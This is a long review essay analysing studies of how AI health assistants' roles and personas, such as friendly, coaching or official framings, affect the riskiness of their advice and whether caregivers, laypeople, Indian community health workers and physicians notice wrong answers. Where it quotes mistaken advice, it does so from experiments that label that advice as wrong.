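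Although Inform is the most informational role, it was rarely riskier than either control. The one exception was Llama on purely emotional posts, where the score rose from 8.3% to 14.8%. That result is doubtful because the published table gives Llama the same two control scores for purely emotional posts as for posts that sought no support, which looks like a copying error.

The Listen role, the least directive, was riskier than Default in four comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini, this happened only on posts that asked for information. One possible explanation is that the judge counts an unanswered question as inattention, and it may do the same when a reply doesn't address the danger to a mother who has got out of the front door. Coach could be marked down for the opposite reason, because its instructions minimize emotional validation and require it to judge urgency from a single post. With MedGemma,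 the four roles differed more in inattention than in any other category. This fits both explanations, but the published tests don't show which role did worst.

Reply length may be a simpler explanation for Llama's results. Llama's six conditions differed most in inaccuracy. All four roles produced shorter replies than the controls did, and shorter replies contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

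All three models were small. A larger one might carry out the same roles differently, but it wouldn't necessarily start from a lower risk. In the *RubRIX* experiments, without a role, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 5.1% on dementia posts and GPT-4o-mini scored 4.3%.

Revising a reply may matter as much as the choice of role. Goel and colleagues gave each model the judge's verdict on its reply and asked it to revise. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 97%, from about 1.3 "yes" answers per reply to almost none. The same judge scored the revisions, so part of the gain may come from satisfying that judge. Clinicians compared 50 pairs of replies from six models and found modest improvements in empathy, along with some inaccuracies that persisted or were new. One revised reply, for example, recommended a "sunshine list" that probably doesn't exist.

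### What readers trusted

Goel and colleagues recruited 125 people through Prolific, an online service for research participants, to find out how the roles come across. Each person read up to nine posts, each with one reply, and rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing the role behind them. The last row of the table shows the risk scores averaged over the three models.

| Rating | Default | Retrieval-only | Inform | Coach | Relate | Listen |
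|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, something to act on | 3.68 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 3.94 | 3.08 | 2.66 |
| Emotional support | 3.53 | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 3.83 | 3.12 |
| Safe, respectful and trustworthy | 3.89 | 4.07 | 4.11 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.45 |
| Average risk score | 14.1% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 12.4% |

Coach and Inform replies were rated clearly more helpful than Relate and Listen replies. On trustworthiness, only Listen differed significantly from the other roles. An Inform reply was 33 percentage points more likely to outscore a Listen reply than to be outscored by it, while the difference between Coach and Relate was only 4 points.

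The claim that people trust directive, informational roles more is therefore true only compared with Listen. Relate offers comfort and hardly any guidance, yet readers found it as trustworthy as Coach. The claim about risk doesn't fit Inform, which had the highest trust rating and the second-lowest average risk. That claim fits Coach better, since readers trusted Coach about as much as Inform and Relate even though its replies were riskier with two of the three models.

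The evidence that readers failed to notice risk is stronger than the evidence that they preferred directive advice. Llama's Retrieval-only replies had the highest overall rating of all 18 combinations of model and condition (3.98) and the second-highest risk score. Its Listen replies were among the safer ones but had the second-lowest rating (3.11). Across the 18 combinations, risk score and overall rating correlate at only about 0.06 when the four kinds of post are weighted equally, as they were in the rating study. If readers could spot the risks, the correlation would be clearly negative. This figure is rough because each combination had only about 60 ratings. The overall rating also covers helpfulness and sincerity as well as trust.

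The raters were members of the public, not caregivers, and a caregiver might notice sooner when a reply gets something wrong about dementia. The trust question combined safety, respect and trustworthiness, so some raters may have agreed because a reply was polite.

Listen's ratings may have been low partly because the study allowed only one reply and Listen's replies were the shortest. Reflective listening is well established in human counselling, but a counsellor who holds back advice in the first five minutes can give it later. Goel and colleagues worry that people who find a cautious assistant unhelpful will move to a more confident one with weaker safeguards.

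### Whom people want to talk to

People may rate a coach's advice highly but still not want to confide in a coach. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, surveyed 148 undergraduates about two kinds of chatbot, a structured coach or counsellor and a warm friend or companion. Many students would rather discuss a personal problem with the friend, or with an ordinary commercial chatbot, than with the coach. Students wanted different things from the two kinds, and their preference between them varied with their well-being and trust in AI.

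In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who give advice for a living, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compared replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline without knowing who had written them. They ranked the advice of GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the highest-rated human replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a language model can be a good coach but are unsure whether it can be a good friend.

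These preferences may be compatible with the caregiving ratings, because Goel's participants judged a reply to a stranger's problem, where practical steps are the obvious thing to want, while the students were thinking about their own problems. If caregivers are like the students, the daughter in the example may tell a friendly chatbot about her mother's escape and get comfort but no suggestion to install a door alarm. A friend-like assistant therefore needs to recognize danger at least as well as a coach-like one.

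An assistant with a face may put people off before it has given any advice. Mozgai, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Judgment in the Age of AI*, showed 354 US adults a ten-second video in which an animated woman introduced herself as a source of support for caregivers. Participants then explained in their own words how likely they were to use such an assistant.

| Concern mentioned | Never encountered AI tools | Had used AI tools |
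|---|---|---|
| Limits of the figure's ability or their own | 21.1% | 10.0% |
| Anything about its role as a human-like companion | 25.4% | 41.4% |
| Discomfort with a human-like figure in particular | 8.5% | 17.1% |
| Trust, privacy or other risks | 7.0% | 20.0% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.019), though the others come close. Mozgai and colleagues think that as people gain experience with AI, they stop doubting whether to use it and instead make more specific criticisms of how it behaves. But people who use AI may also differ in age or education, and the study didn't follow anyone as they gained experience. People were about equally likely to prefer human contact, and to complain about missing empathy, whatever their experience with AI, so familiarity doesn't seem to remove those objections.

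### The same kind words from a person

An assistant in a supportive role is also at a disadvantage because readers know it isn't a person. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people, in which AI wrote sympathetic replies to participants' own emotional situations. Some participants read that a human had written the reply, and others that an AI had. Replies labelled as human seemed more empathic and supportive, and led to more positive and fewer negative feelings.

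Participants who suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped the supposed human rated the reply as less empathic and supportive, which weakened the label effect. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and several language models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

This last result matters for support roles because Relate consists almost entirely of shared feeling and care. Its instructions tell the model to speak as someone who knows caregiving from experience, which no language model does. Goel's participants knew that AI had written the replies but still gave Relate the highest rating for emotional support. They might have rated the same words higher from a real caregiver, but the study did not test this.

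The review *AI-Generated Empathy* suggests that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. They also tend to prefer human empathy when they can choose, even if they have to wait for it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* argues that an advantage in quality means little if people don't seek out AI's empathy.

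Readers aren't necessarily wrong to rate the same words as less empathetic when they come from an AI. Empathy includes caring about the other person, and readers may reasonably doubt that a language model cares. That doubt would be a poor reason to reject the advice about the door alarm, because practical advice, like a dose of medicine, can be correct whoever recommends it. Rubin's studies were about emotional support, so *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* urges caution in applying them to patients and doctors. However, Reis and colleagues found a similar loss of perceived empathy when medical advice carried an AI label.

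### Whether a persona makes people check

If readers can't tell risky advice from safe advice by reading it, they could open its sources. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tested whether an assistant's persona affects how often people open them. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, wrote two versions of a conversation of three questions and answers about coffee and heart health. The friendly version used jokes, emojis and informal language, and said that filtered coffee was less likely to mess up your cholesterol. The scientific version used statistics and technical terms, and described filtered coffee as "less atherogenic".

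Both versions made the same claims, one of which was wrong. Each answer also linked to two pages with correct information, so anyone who opened the right page could find the mistake. The 57 participants each saw one version and then answered three true-or-false questions for a small bonus.

The persona changed whether people saw the assistant as an expert. In a separate test, 28 of 42 descriptions of the scientific version were "health expert", compared with 11 of 44 for the friendly one. But in the main experiment, people rated the two versions almost equally competent, at 11.39 for the scientific version and 11.45 for the friendly one on a scale from 3 to 15. The versions also did not differ detectably in any kind of trust, in how often people agreed with the assistant, or in how many questions they got right.

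Two thirds of participants (38 of 57) opened no sources. The persona had no significant overall effect on how many different links people opened. Degachi and colleagues report that people loaded source pages more often with the friendly version (p = 0.007) and conclude that persona design is a promising way to encourage people to check sources.

This result is weak. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, making up a large part of the total. The statistical model assumes that the variance of these counts roughly equals their mean after adjusting for the predictors. The raw variance was about 16 times the mean, so the p-value is probably much too small. The model also used 17 predictors for 57 people, only 19 of whom had opened anything.

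The results for health literacy, a person's ability to find, understand and use health information, have the same weakness but are more interesting. The 17 people with low health literacy opened links more often with the scientific version, while the high-literacy group did so more often with the friendly one. Degachi and colleagues had expected the scientific style to discourage checking, especially among people with low health literacy. Low-literacy participants also saw more risk in the scientific version (9.10 against 8.14, on the same 3-to-15 scale).

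Perhaps they checked more because the technical language was hard to follow, which some participants complained about. Degachi and colleagues suggest that, for people with low health literacy, an assistant could use a warm, informal style when it is confident and a colder, scientific one when it is not. That might prompt more checking, but the people who already struggle most would find the least certain answers hardest to understand. A simpler option is for the assistant to say that it is unsure and quote the relevant sentence from its source.

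Several participants found the links reassuring without opening them, and a quotation might help with this problem too. One participant was satisfied because the assistant had included sources, but admitted to not having checked any. Another used chatbots to get information in one place, and would have gone to Google if they had wanted to visit other pages.

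## Readers who rated wrong medical advice as trustworthy

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge medical advice from the text alone, as they have to when they don't open an assistant's sources. Participants trusted AI answers that physicians had graded as inaccurate about as much as they trusted doctors' answers. It is less clear how inaccurate those AI answers were.

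The researchers took 150 patient questions and doctors' answers to them from HealthTap, an online health platform. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, answered the same questions. Four physicians then graded the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes" if everything in it was accurate, "no" if it included something inaccurate, or "maybe" if it was debatable or depended heavily on the situation.

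An answer counted as high-accuracy if it received no "no" ratings and at most two "maybes". One with mostly "maybes" or worse counted as low-accuracy, so an answer could fall into this group without any physician finding a definite mistake in it. There were 84 high-accuracy answers and 66 low-accuracy ones. For the experiments, the researchers chose 30 answers from each group and 30 written by doctors, and each participant read ten of these, chosen at random.

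### Doctor or AI?

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, which is close to chance. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

People also had trouble recognising answers from a somewhat newer model. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) showed 252 people in the UK three answers each, written either by physicians on Reddit or by GPT-3.5. Participants correctly identified the source of 1.42 answers on average when the topic was diabetes and 2.02 when it was back pain, compared with 1.5 expected from guessing. Neither a short training exercise nor experience of living with the condition made a detectable difference.

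Participants looked for signs of a human author, such as emotion and personal detail. In comments on the AI's answers, 29 people said the diabetes advice showed emotion, and only one said this about the back-pain advice. This may be why the diabetes answers fooled more of them.

Not knowing who wrote an answer does no harm if the reader can still tell whether it is right. The second experiment by Shekar and colleagues comes closer to testing whether readers can. In it, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source, while imagining that they had asked their own doctor the question.

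| Rating (1–5 unless marked) | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Valid (share saying yes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

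High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' answers on the first four measures. Low-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better only on understanding, but they did not score significantly worse on any measure. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in what people said they would do next.

The paper also warns that participants were inclined to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek unnecessary medical attention. Participants said they would probably follow the low-accuracy answers, but the physicians had graded the answers for accuracy, not harm. Nobody determined which of the imagined patients needed a doctor, and seeing one after a doubtful answer may be the safest choice.

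Later work sometimes overstates the result. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study, apparently this one, as finding that patients often trust AI advice more than clinicians' advice even when it is demonstrably incorrect. The participants were not patients, and although they trusted the low-accuracy AI answers more than the doctors' answers, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

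### The "doctor" label

In the third experiment, 100 people gave the same ratings after reading that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so they were often false.

| Trustworthiness (1–5) | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| High-accuracy AI | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
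| Low-accuracy AI | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

The "doctor" label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers by 0.45 points compared with either of the other labels, but had no detectable effect on trust in low-accuracy ones (p = 0.49). Shekar and colleagues tested each kind of answer separately, and a significant result for only one doesn't establish that the label affected them differently.

Labelling answers "doctor assisted by AI" rather than "doctor" did not increase trust, and it significantly reduced trust in both doctors' answers and high-accuracy AI answers. In labelling experiments, Reis and colleagues likewise found no benefit from telling people that a doctor had revised a chatbot's advice. None of the labels significantly changed whether people said they would follow the advice or seek care.

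### How inaccurate were the answers?

Judging by physicians' grades, participants over-trusted the AI's low-accuracy answers. They trusted these answers about as much as the doctors' answers, which the physicians graded higher. On a scale of 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no", a low-accuracy answer received at most 9 points from four physicians, or 2.25 per physician. Three of the same physicians later graded the doctors' answers and gave them an average of 2.71.

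However, these physicians knew which answers came from AI. Six other physicians graded both kinds of answer without knowing the source, with three grading each answer.

| Average score (3–9) | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, source unknown | 8.24 | 8.11 |
| Accuracy, source known | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Completeness, source unknown | 7.43 | 7.23 |
| Completeness, source known | 7.29 | 6.29 |

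Physicians who didn't know the source found the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors'. They deducted 0.89 points per AI answer, which is less than one "maybe" among three graders. Physicians who knew the source deducted 2.00. Both groups gave the doctors' answers nearly the same score, so the second group wasn't simply stricter.

Shekar and colleagues interpret this as bias against AI. But physicians who knew that AI wrote an answer may have looked harder for mistakes and found real ones. The study measured accuracy only by physicians' opinions, so it can't show which explanation is right. If the physicians who knew the source graded too harshly, some of the "low-accuracy" answers were fine, and participants were right to trust them.

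Participants called 95% of the AI's high-accuracy answers and 87% of its low-accuracy answers valid, a gap of only 8 percentage points. This comparison excludes the doctors' answers. The gap was similar in the third experiment, at 6 to 10 percentage points depending on the label. In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, the gap was about 53 percentage points, and people's trust was 2 points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong.

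The mistakes in that survey were often crude. One chatbot told a user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", and only 11% of participants thought this was accurate. But 36% accepted a chatbot's suggestion that a headache with disturbed vision was probably eye strain or dehydration. Readers seem much better at rejecting advice that contradicts what they know than advice that is merely doubtful or sounds plausible.

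### What made the AI convincing

Length can't explain the AI's high ratings in this study. Doctors' answers averaged 47 words, high-accuracy AI answers 44 and low-accuracy ones 40. The answers also didn't differ significantly in emotional tone or in a standard readability score, which depends on the length of words and sentences.

Participants nevertheless found the AI's answers easier to understand, probably because a readability formula doesn't detect muddled writing. Among the published examples, a doctor's advice on taping fingers has several typing errors and an unclosed bracket. Another doctor's answer begins by repeating the patient's question almost word for word. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that HealthTap's doctors tend to answer voluntarily. These answers may therefore not be their best efforts, and part of the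 AI's lead may be due to the doctors' hurried typing.

Fluent writing can also hide a weak answer. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that a collapsed lung is the usual cause, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to. If the doctor is right, this reply is misleading, even though it sounds balanced and careful.

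Laypeople have trouble judging whether an answer is complete, because they need to know what it should include to notice what is missing. Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more complete than the doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference between the two. The two groups judged somewhat different sets of answers, but clear prose may have made participants think nothing was missing.

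In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers to general questions but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Citations can mislead even experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one.

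Wrong advice can also be convincing because it is familiar. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, interviewed 200 adults on a campus in Bangalore, India, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics for viral infections. Half compared a chatbot that followed medical guidelines with one that recommended common but inappropriate treatments, such as antibiotics for a cold. Most preferred the second, relying on experience that included a lot of poor prescribing. The other half saw the correct advice with a short note, for instance that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, and preferences shifted towards it.

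### Newer tests with clearer mistakes

GPT-3 is old, but newer systems still make medical mistakes. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, included inaccurate or misleading information in about a fifth of their answers to health questions.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether readers notice wrong advice, because its wrong answers were definitely wrong. In June 2025, the researchers showed each of 5,151 US adults who use AI one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The correct medical answer gave a usual starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the incorrect one gave 500 mg.

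Across the three topics, participants rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a correct answer would be higher than a random rating of an incorrect one only about 55% of the time. The difference in trust was 0.08 standard deviations, and it rose to 1.94 once participants learned whether the answer was right, so they cared about accuracy but had barely been able to detect it.

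Some participants also saw a sign that the chatbot had high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being correct did. Medical answers got the lowest ratings for trust and accuracy, but among participants who saw a sign of confidence, the effect of correctness on perceived accuracy did not differ detectably between topics.

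People understandably don't know the dose of labetalol, which is why they ask, and both versions of the answer told them to consult a professional. The experiment measured what readers can detect from one screenshot, not whether they would follow the advice. Shekar's participants also judged single answers to other people's questions. They were mostly under 50, couldn't ask follow-up questions, and only stated what they would do.

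*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring behaviour, since it recorded whether people agreed with a model's answers. Participants who saw no explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones. They probably agreed more often with wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, so the model's wrong answers would often have matched participants' own guesses. People don't usually do worse than chance, but they may on medical questions where a mistaken belief is common.

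Outside such experiments, people can check what a chatbot tells them. In a survey of 1,000 US AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. People may overstate how often they check, given that two thirds of the participants in Degachi's coffee experiment opened no sources. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 15 people looked up health information with chatbots. Five compared the answers with familiar websites such as Mayo Clinic's. When answers were long, five focused on bold headings or highlighted phrases, and three scanned for words such as "doctor" or "blood test". A reader who skims like this might find the instruction to see a doctor but miss a wrong dose. To learn how often that happens, researchers have to watch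 people use a chatbot and record what they decide, as a trial of chatbots for symptoms has done.

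## Community health workers in India and two ways of framing advice

Community health workers know more about medicine than the public and less than doctors, so they can catch some of a chatbot's mistakes, but the ones they miss affect patients.

In India, these workers include Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, women who visit homes in their own villages for the public health system. India had more than 1.04 million ASHAs in September 2026, according to IANS's *Over 10.40 lakh ASHAs, 10.58 lakh Anganwadi workers strengthening rural institutions* (2026). They track pregnancies and vaccinations, hand out contraceptives and medicines, and counsel families who may not want the care they are offered. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASHAs receive two to four weeks of training.

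ASHAs often have to decide what to do next without a doctor nearby. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* describes one who saw that a newborn was underweight but did not know how serious this was. She asked a chatbot what a baby of that age should weigh, and then what to do.

### A friend with government backing

ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions using GPT-4 and official health documents. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (*ASHABot*, 2024) studied its use by 20 community health workers (ASHAs) in Rajasthan, who sent it 1,761 messages in 107 days. ASHAs would normally ask their supervising nurse, but one or two nurses cover four or five villages. Some ASHAs also feared a scolding for not knowing the basics, or were too embarrassed to ask a male doctor about vaginal discharge. One ASHA who had mixed up two babies' vaccines at a crowded session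 asked the chatbot about it.

ASHABot's display name described it as a female friend of ASHAs, while its welcome messages stressed its partnership with the state health ministry. The ASHAs trusted it, and were more inclined to believe the chatbot than their nurse if the two disagreed. One explained that "whatever the government says is correct". But since ASHABot presented itself as both a friend and an authority, and its answers were mostly right, the deployment can't show how much each contributed to their trust.

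### Four versions of the same advice

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Designing with Culture*, tested the two framings separately. In August 2024, they interviewed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, none of whom had used a chatbot based on a large language model. On average, the women were 41 years old and had done the job for 15 years. They looked at pictures of WhatsApp conversations in Hindi instead of using a working chatbot.

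The chatbot had four versions, each with its own name, picture and style. The table shows how each answered a question about when to give BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine.

| Version | Picture | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A robot | States the rule without a source |
| Statistics | A group of ASHAs | Reports what most ASHAs in the area do |
| Friend | One ASHA holding a card | "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said BCG should be given at birth" |
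| Authority | The health department's emblem | "As per Health Department guidelines, BCG must be given at birth" |

Each ASHA first saw the versions in two pairs and chose the one she preferred from each. She then read four conversations, each with one question and one answer, and said whether she would follow the advice.

Two of the four cases were clear because official rules settle them. The other two were ambiguous because official guidance often clashes with conditions in the village. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family resists. Under the official guidance, the right answer was to keep counselling the family and the wrong answer was to stop.

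About half of the answers were deliberately wrong, so the experiment can measure calibration directly. However, it relies on what workers said they would do rather than what they did in a patient's home.

### Who followed the wrong advice

The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of answers.

| Version | Right advice followed, clear cases | Wrong advice followed, clear cases | Right advice followed, ambiguous cases | Wrong advice followed, ambiguous cases |
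|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Statistics | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Friend | 9 of 12 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Authority | 19 of 21 (90%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

Across both kinds of case, ASHAs accepted 34 of the friend bot's 36 wrong answers but only 2 of the authority bot's 25. They accepted right answers at similar rates, 24 of 28 from the friend bot and 35 of 39 from the authority bot. With the authority bot, the acceptance rate was about 82 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, while with the friend bot it was about 9 points lower. The supportive framing thus led ASHAs to defer much more often than the official one did, and nearly all of the difference came from accepting wrong answers.

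In clear cases, ASHAs said that the friendly tone felt like a colleague confirming something they already did every day. One called her response "just a quick yes". Another knew the right answer but "slowed down and compared" when the advice came in an official style, and so noticed the mistake. The claim that the friend bot sped up acceptance and the authority bot prompted checking is based on the women's own accounts in interviews, since nobody timed their decisions.

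In ambiguous cases, workers relied on the colleague's story when they lacked the knowledge to judge the advice themselves. The friend bot told one ASHA that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of this rule and was confused. But the bot added that another ASHA from her own health centre had given the same advice, so she agreed, thinking it might be an update she hadn't learned about. If she had followed this advice in her work, a child could have gone without the vaccine.

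The figures give little support to Wadhwa and colleagues' conclusion that framing had stronger effects in ambiguous cases. Acceptance of the friend bot's wrong answers rose from 18 of 20 in clear cases to 16 of 16 in ambiguous ones, which could easily be chance, and the authority bot's results hardly changed. Over all four versions, discrimination was 26.0 points in clear cases and 23.8 in ambiguous ones. The statistics bot did worse in ambiguous cases, but a change of three or four answers would erase most of that difference. Workers believed the friend bot's mistakes in both kinds of case, though their reasons for believing it may well have differed.

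The paper also reports the same regression coefficients for the ambiguous and clear cases, apparently by mistake, since they match only the clear ones. The main result doesn't depend on these coefficients. In ambiguous cases, the health workers accepted 16 of 16 wrong answers from the friend bot and 8 of 15 from the neutral bot (p = 0.002 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples).

### Why the official voice may have helped

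The authority bot reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 18 of 33 with the neutral bot to 2 of 25, without reducing acceptance of right ones. This is unexpected because a fixed cue would normally affect both in the same way.

Wadhwa and colleagues think that the bureaucratic tone interrupted the workers' routine and made them reflect. That may be part of the explanation, but the framings also changed what the chatbot was claiming. When the authority bot gave a wrong answer, it made a false statement about government guidelines. These women had learned the guidelines in training and used them for an average of 15 years, so the official wording directed them to knowledge that could expose the mistake. The friend bot presented the same wrong answer as something a colleague, Radhika, had done, which an ASHA has no way to check.

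If this explanation is right, the benefit wouldn't extend to patients. Someone who has never read the guidelines can't notice that a chatbot has misquoted them, and might accept a mistake more readily because it comes with a department's emblem. The experiment included only trained workers, so it didn't test this.

The gap between 94% and 8% is also far larger than the effects of white coats and job titles in other experiments, which is a reason to replicate the study. Each level of difficulty had only five questions, and the researchers did not balance them perfectly across the four versions. If the authority bot happened to get the most obvious mistakes, some of its advantage would come from the questions. But Wadhwa and colleagues describe the overall distribution as comparable, and only a severe imbalance would explain a gap this wide.

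### Experience made less difference than it seems

According to the paper, less experienced ASHAs followed 97.4% of the friend bot's advice in ambiguous cases, while more experienced ASHAs were about 15% less trusting overall. In clear cases, ASHAs with more experience and education also seemed less likely to accept wrong advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the sample was too small to detect anything but large differences between groups.

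The 97.4% is also hard to reconcile with the other results. In ambiguous cases, ASHAs accepted the friend bot's advice in 31 of 32 answers. Any group that included the one refusal would have an acceptance rate of at most 96.9%, and any other group would have a rate of 100%. The 97.4% may therefore come from a statistical model or include the clear cases. Either way, experience can't have protected workers much from the friend bot in ambiguous cases, because almost all of them accepted its advice.

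Experience may have affected which version the women liked. Those with at least 15 years in the job were 16 percentage points more likely to prefer the friend or statistics bot, though this too could be chance (p = 0.18). Some veterans said they had grown sceptical of orders from above. A newer ASHA said she found departmental guidelines easier to follow because she didn't yet know the colleagues the friend bot mentioned. In an ambiguous case, though, she believed the friend bot because "another ASHA here does it".

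### The favourite was the least safe

Workers preferred the friend bot in 53 of its 61 comparisons, the statistics bot in 36, the neutral bot in 22 and the authority bot in 11. But they were worst at rejecting the friend bot's mistakes, and the authority bot, which they liked least, helped them most.

The order in the middle is less certain. All 19 women who compared the neutral and authority bots preferred the neutral one, and all 20 who compared the statistics and neutral bots preferred the statistics one. These results suggest that hardly anyone would prefer the authority bot to the statistics bot, yet 9 of 22 did.

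The women had good reasons for liking the friend bot. Many already phone another ASHA before trying a supervisor. One had typed 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100, and when she apologised, her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues and told her she might as well leave the job. After that she stopped asking about her errors. She thought she would learn faster from a chatbot that told her about others who had made similar mistakes. Another worker found the authority bot "too formal and heavy", as if it were checking up on her.

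These preferences matter for safety too, because an assistant that nobody wants to consult doesn't prevent many mistakes. But the risk of the friendly framing is easy to underestimate when an assistant is usually right. When project staff piloted ASHABot, 9 of 299 answers were inaccurate, about 3%. That would be about 30 wrong answers in every 1,000. At the rates in the experiment, workers would follow about 28 of these if they came from the friend bot and 2 if they came from the authority bot. The friend bot would probably still score higher in a satisfaction survey.

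### Trust in a colleague who doesn't exist

Warmth alone may not explain the friend bot's results, because its replies also offered apparent evidence by describing how a nearby colleague had handled the same problem. Such accounts are often good evidence in ordinary life, since another ASHA may know better than a distant department which referrals will go through and what a family will accept. The statistics bot also appealed to colleagues, but without a named person or a story, and workers accepted 20 of its 29 wrong answers. The story and the friendly tone therefore seem to have increased acceptance of wrong answers, though the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't measure whether workers saw the friend bot as more caring or more competent.

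Wadhwa and colleagues argue that trusting a colleague is sensible but becomes dangerous when a chatbot imitates one. A real Radhika would have to face her colleagues if her advice harmed a child. The chatbot's colleagues were also invented. For the resisting family, the statistics bot's right answer was that 81% of local ASHAs keep counselling, and its wrong answer was that 81% stop. A health service that used such messages would need true stories and figures, and even a true story may describe bad practice.

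They propose that a chatbot should use colleagues' stories while a worker is exploring a subject, then switch to an official voice with a citation before she gives a dose or refers a patient. It could also combine the two by telling her what a colleague did and adding that the guidelines recommend the same. The experiment tested neither idea. The combined message would give her guidelines to check, but the friendly story might lead her not to check them.

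Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the authority bot's advantage might also fade with use. The ASHAs who used ASHABot first tested it with questions they could already answer, and checked it less and less as it kept getting them right. Its government backing reinforced their trust over these months and did not seem to keep them cautious. Checking advice against what one already knows can also lead to errors. The most active user rejected ASHABot's correct instruction to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach because she believed they should be taken at night after food, and her nurse agreed with her.

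These tools are spreading. Microsoft reported that 869 ASHAs had joined ASHABot, and in March 2026 the health department of Thane district launched an app with an AI chatbot for ASHAs (Sayyed, 2026, *Thane District Launches 'ASHA Sparsh' App*). The workers' trust can also pass to their patients. One ASHA showed ASHABot's correct and reassuring answer to two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them infertile, and both came for the injection the next morning. Several of the 20 ASHAs whom Sehgal and colleagues studied wanted to play a training chatbot's voice to patients' families, although the chatbot was meant for practising difficult conversations.

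## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

The ASHAs in Rajasthan caught most of the official-sounding bot's mistakes, apparently because they knew the guidelines it misquoted. Physicians know far more medicine, and in experiments their expertise helps them catch wrong advice, but they still accept a large share of it and also reject a good deal of right advice.

### Wrong recommendations in three of six cases

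In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical references.

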